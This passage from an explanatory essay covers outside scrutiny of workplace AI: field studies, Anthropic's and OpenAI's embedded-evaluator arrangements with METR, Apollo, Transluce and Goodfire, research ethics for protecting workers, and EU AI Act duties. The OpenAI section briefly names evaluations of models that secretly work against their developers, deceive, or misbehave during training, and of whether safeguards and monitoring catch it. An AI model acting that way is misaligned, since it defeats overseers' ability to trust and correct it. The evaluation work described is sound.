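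Recruitment was difficult even though Cheon avoided Amazon. Many of the workers Cheon approached did not believe the study was independent of the company. Others cited their confidentiality agreements or had no energy to talk. Thirteen of the 16 who took part were in their twenties, and people who discuss their jobs online may have stronger opinions than their colleagues. The study therefore can't show how common these practices are.

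In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe following the drug maker AstraZeneca for 12 months, with its cooperation, as it prepared for and went through an audit of how well it applied its ethical principles for AI. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, taking notes rather than recording. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate through a studentship, which helped them get access. They signed a confidentiality agreement with the outside auditor and do not name it, so readers can't look into that firm's other dealings with AstraZeneca.

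The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time, but the auditors tested no AI systems. They relied on interviews with decision-makers and on sample documents. They also depended on the business to choose which projects they examined closely, because there was no full list of its AI systems. When they asked about the data behind one system, an employee said only the outside partner had it.

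Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that researchers may feel pressure to please a company that funds them. They still reported some awkward findings. For example, people in parts of AstraZeneca had not heard of the document explaining the principles, even during the audit. They also found that managers had discussed the principles with their teams because the audit was approaching. The auditors were therefore partly measuring the effect of their own visit, as observers do when they watch openly in a hospital.

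Neither study could establish what the software did. The warehouse researchers had workers' accounts of the tracking system but no access to it, and the auditors had AstraZeneca's documents but ran no tests.

### Six evaluators with company laptops

Some AI companies now give outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can use company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

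Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report, needs approval to publish.

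Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR has access by invitation. Experts told Reuters they worry about the independence of evaluators whom the companies choose.

For an earlier project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project was separate from the new programme, and its looser rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms the important evidence that was missing.

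Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a post that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons may be sound, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most want evidence.

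METR has been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models available in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access could still hesitate to criticize it.

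### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The tasks that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors describe cover much less of the company than an employee sees.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
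|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
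| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The fullest published terms of access are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment. It will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Any field researcher could ask for the right to publish refusals, and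 granting it would be little burden to an honest employer.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. Under a rule quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

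Suppose the council imposed the same rule, and a social worker told a researcher that her manager had asked the team to sign drafts without reading them. The researcher could publish this only if the council confirmed it or other evidence, such as logs of drafts signed within seconds, established it. The rule protects the council from rumours, but it also gives managers a say over the accounts they would most like to suppress.

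In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

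thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo will examine how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally, but none of the announced tasks covers customers' workplaces. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data similarly limits what METR can learn about those workplaces. An evaluator could spend months inside either company and learn very little about, for example, how a social worker checks a summary.

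### What the workers risk

The field notes from the benefits office record that Officer B wrongly refused a claim at 10:20 on a Wednesday morning. Her manager could identify her without seeing her name, because the office's logs show who refused a claim at that time. Before sharing anything, the researchers should replace the exact time with something like "a quiet morning". They should also keep the list that links names to codes outside the office, and destroy it as soon as they no longer need it.

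Before the study starts, the employer should promise in writing not to use the findings to discipline anyone. The promise must also cover the employer's own records. For example, if a report explains that officers miss late letters when they read the summary first, a manager could search the logs for everyone who reads it first. Researchers still should not guarantee complete secrecy, because a court might order them to hand over their notes.

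Staff may also find it hard to refuse. If a manager introduces the researcher and waits for an answer, most people will probably say yes. The researcher should ask each person privately and not tell the manager who agreed. Managers can see whom the researcher shadows, so it helps to observe only a random selection of the volunteers. Then they can't tell whether an unobserved employee refused or wasn't picked. European data protection regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, which is another reason not to treat a signed consent form as sufficient protection.

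Removing names protects people much less in a small team. In an office with eight officers, "a man who trained before the tool arrived" may describe only one person. Cheon and Erickson did not name the online communities and described their interviewees only as a group. They labelled quotations by participant, which lets readers tell whether ten quotations came from ten people or two, but also lets them connect one person's remarks. That is unlikely to identify anyone in a workforce as large as Amazon's, but a colleague in the benefits office might recognise someone from three harmless remarks.

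Publishing a workaround may lead the employer to block it. Cheon and Erickson considered whether Amazon would change its systems to prevent the tricks they described. They thought this unlikely, partly because most of the tricks helped workers meet the company's targets. They also expected that workers had kept the most vulnerable tricks to themselves. In the council office, a manager who reads about the dictated lists of risks might ban them as unofficial before the vendor has fixed the fault they correct. Before managers see the draft report, the researchers should show it to staff and ask what in it could hurt them.

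Clients have even less control, since their medical letters and home circumstances appear in recordings of somebody else's work. Researchers can watch the recordings on the office's own computers, blur the names and take away only their notes. They should also keep the material out of any AI transcription service the office hasn't approved. Leaving client records out entirely would be safer but would weaken the study. Researchers in Toronto who did this could not compare AI scribes' drafts with the consultations.

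### When confidentiality would leave someone in danger

Suppose a researcher watches a social worker sign a summary that doesn't mention that the client has stopped taking her heart medicine. Saying nothing would protect the social worker, but the client could die.

Researchers should decide what they would report and tell participants before they agree to take part. In this case, the researcher could ask the social worker to correct the summary on the spot. If that fails, the researcher could tell a named senior professional that the file needs correcting the same day, without commenting on who was at fault. The correction may still reveal who made the mistake, so the employer's promise about discipline matters here too. A past mistake that no longer puts anyone at risk can stay confidential.

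If the tool itself is leaving out falls, the researchers should tell the council and the vendor at once, even though an early fix will change the system they are studying.

An employer might ignore a safety warning, so a confidentiality agreement should say which regulator the researchers may approach. It should also not let the employer delay a safety warning while it reviews a draft paper. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but that process stays within OpenAI and its foundation.

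Employees who speak to outsiders risk more than the outsiders do. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers, who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, dispute OpenAI's account. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors.

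### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that deploy "high-risk" AI systems. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, monitoring workers, and allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor how the system operates. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

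Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before subjecting those workers to a high-risk system at work. Article 26 doesn't require the workers' consent, and it may not cover everyone who uses such a system. An officer who reads AI summaries of other people's claims is not obviously "subject to" the tool in the way a warehouse worker is subject to a system that scores their speed.

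Article 72 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers where relevant. A field study could supply some of this data, but the article doesn't require one, so a provider might rely mostly on logs and complaints.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules for uses such as benefits and employment would apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. The duties in Articles 26 and 72 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they follow this timetable. A British council is outside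 the Act unless the Act's rules on systems whose output is used in the EU apply to it.

A benefits office in the EU might also argue that its summary tool is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment and do not materially influence the decision, although systems that profile people remain high-risk. If field evidence shows that officers regularly refuse claims after reading only the summary, it is hard to argue that the summary doesn't influence their decisions.

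Neither article gives outside researchers a right to enter a workplace, interview staff or see logs. Regulators can demand documents and, under certain conditions, a system's source code. An EU code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, and it covers tests of the model rather than visits to offices. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks, but a researcher who wants to watch officers decide benefit claims still needs the office's permission.
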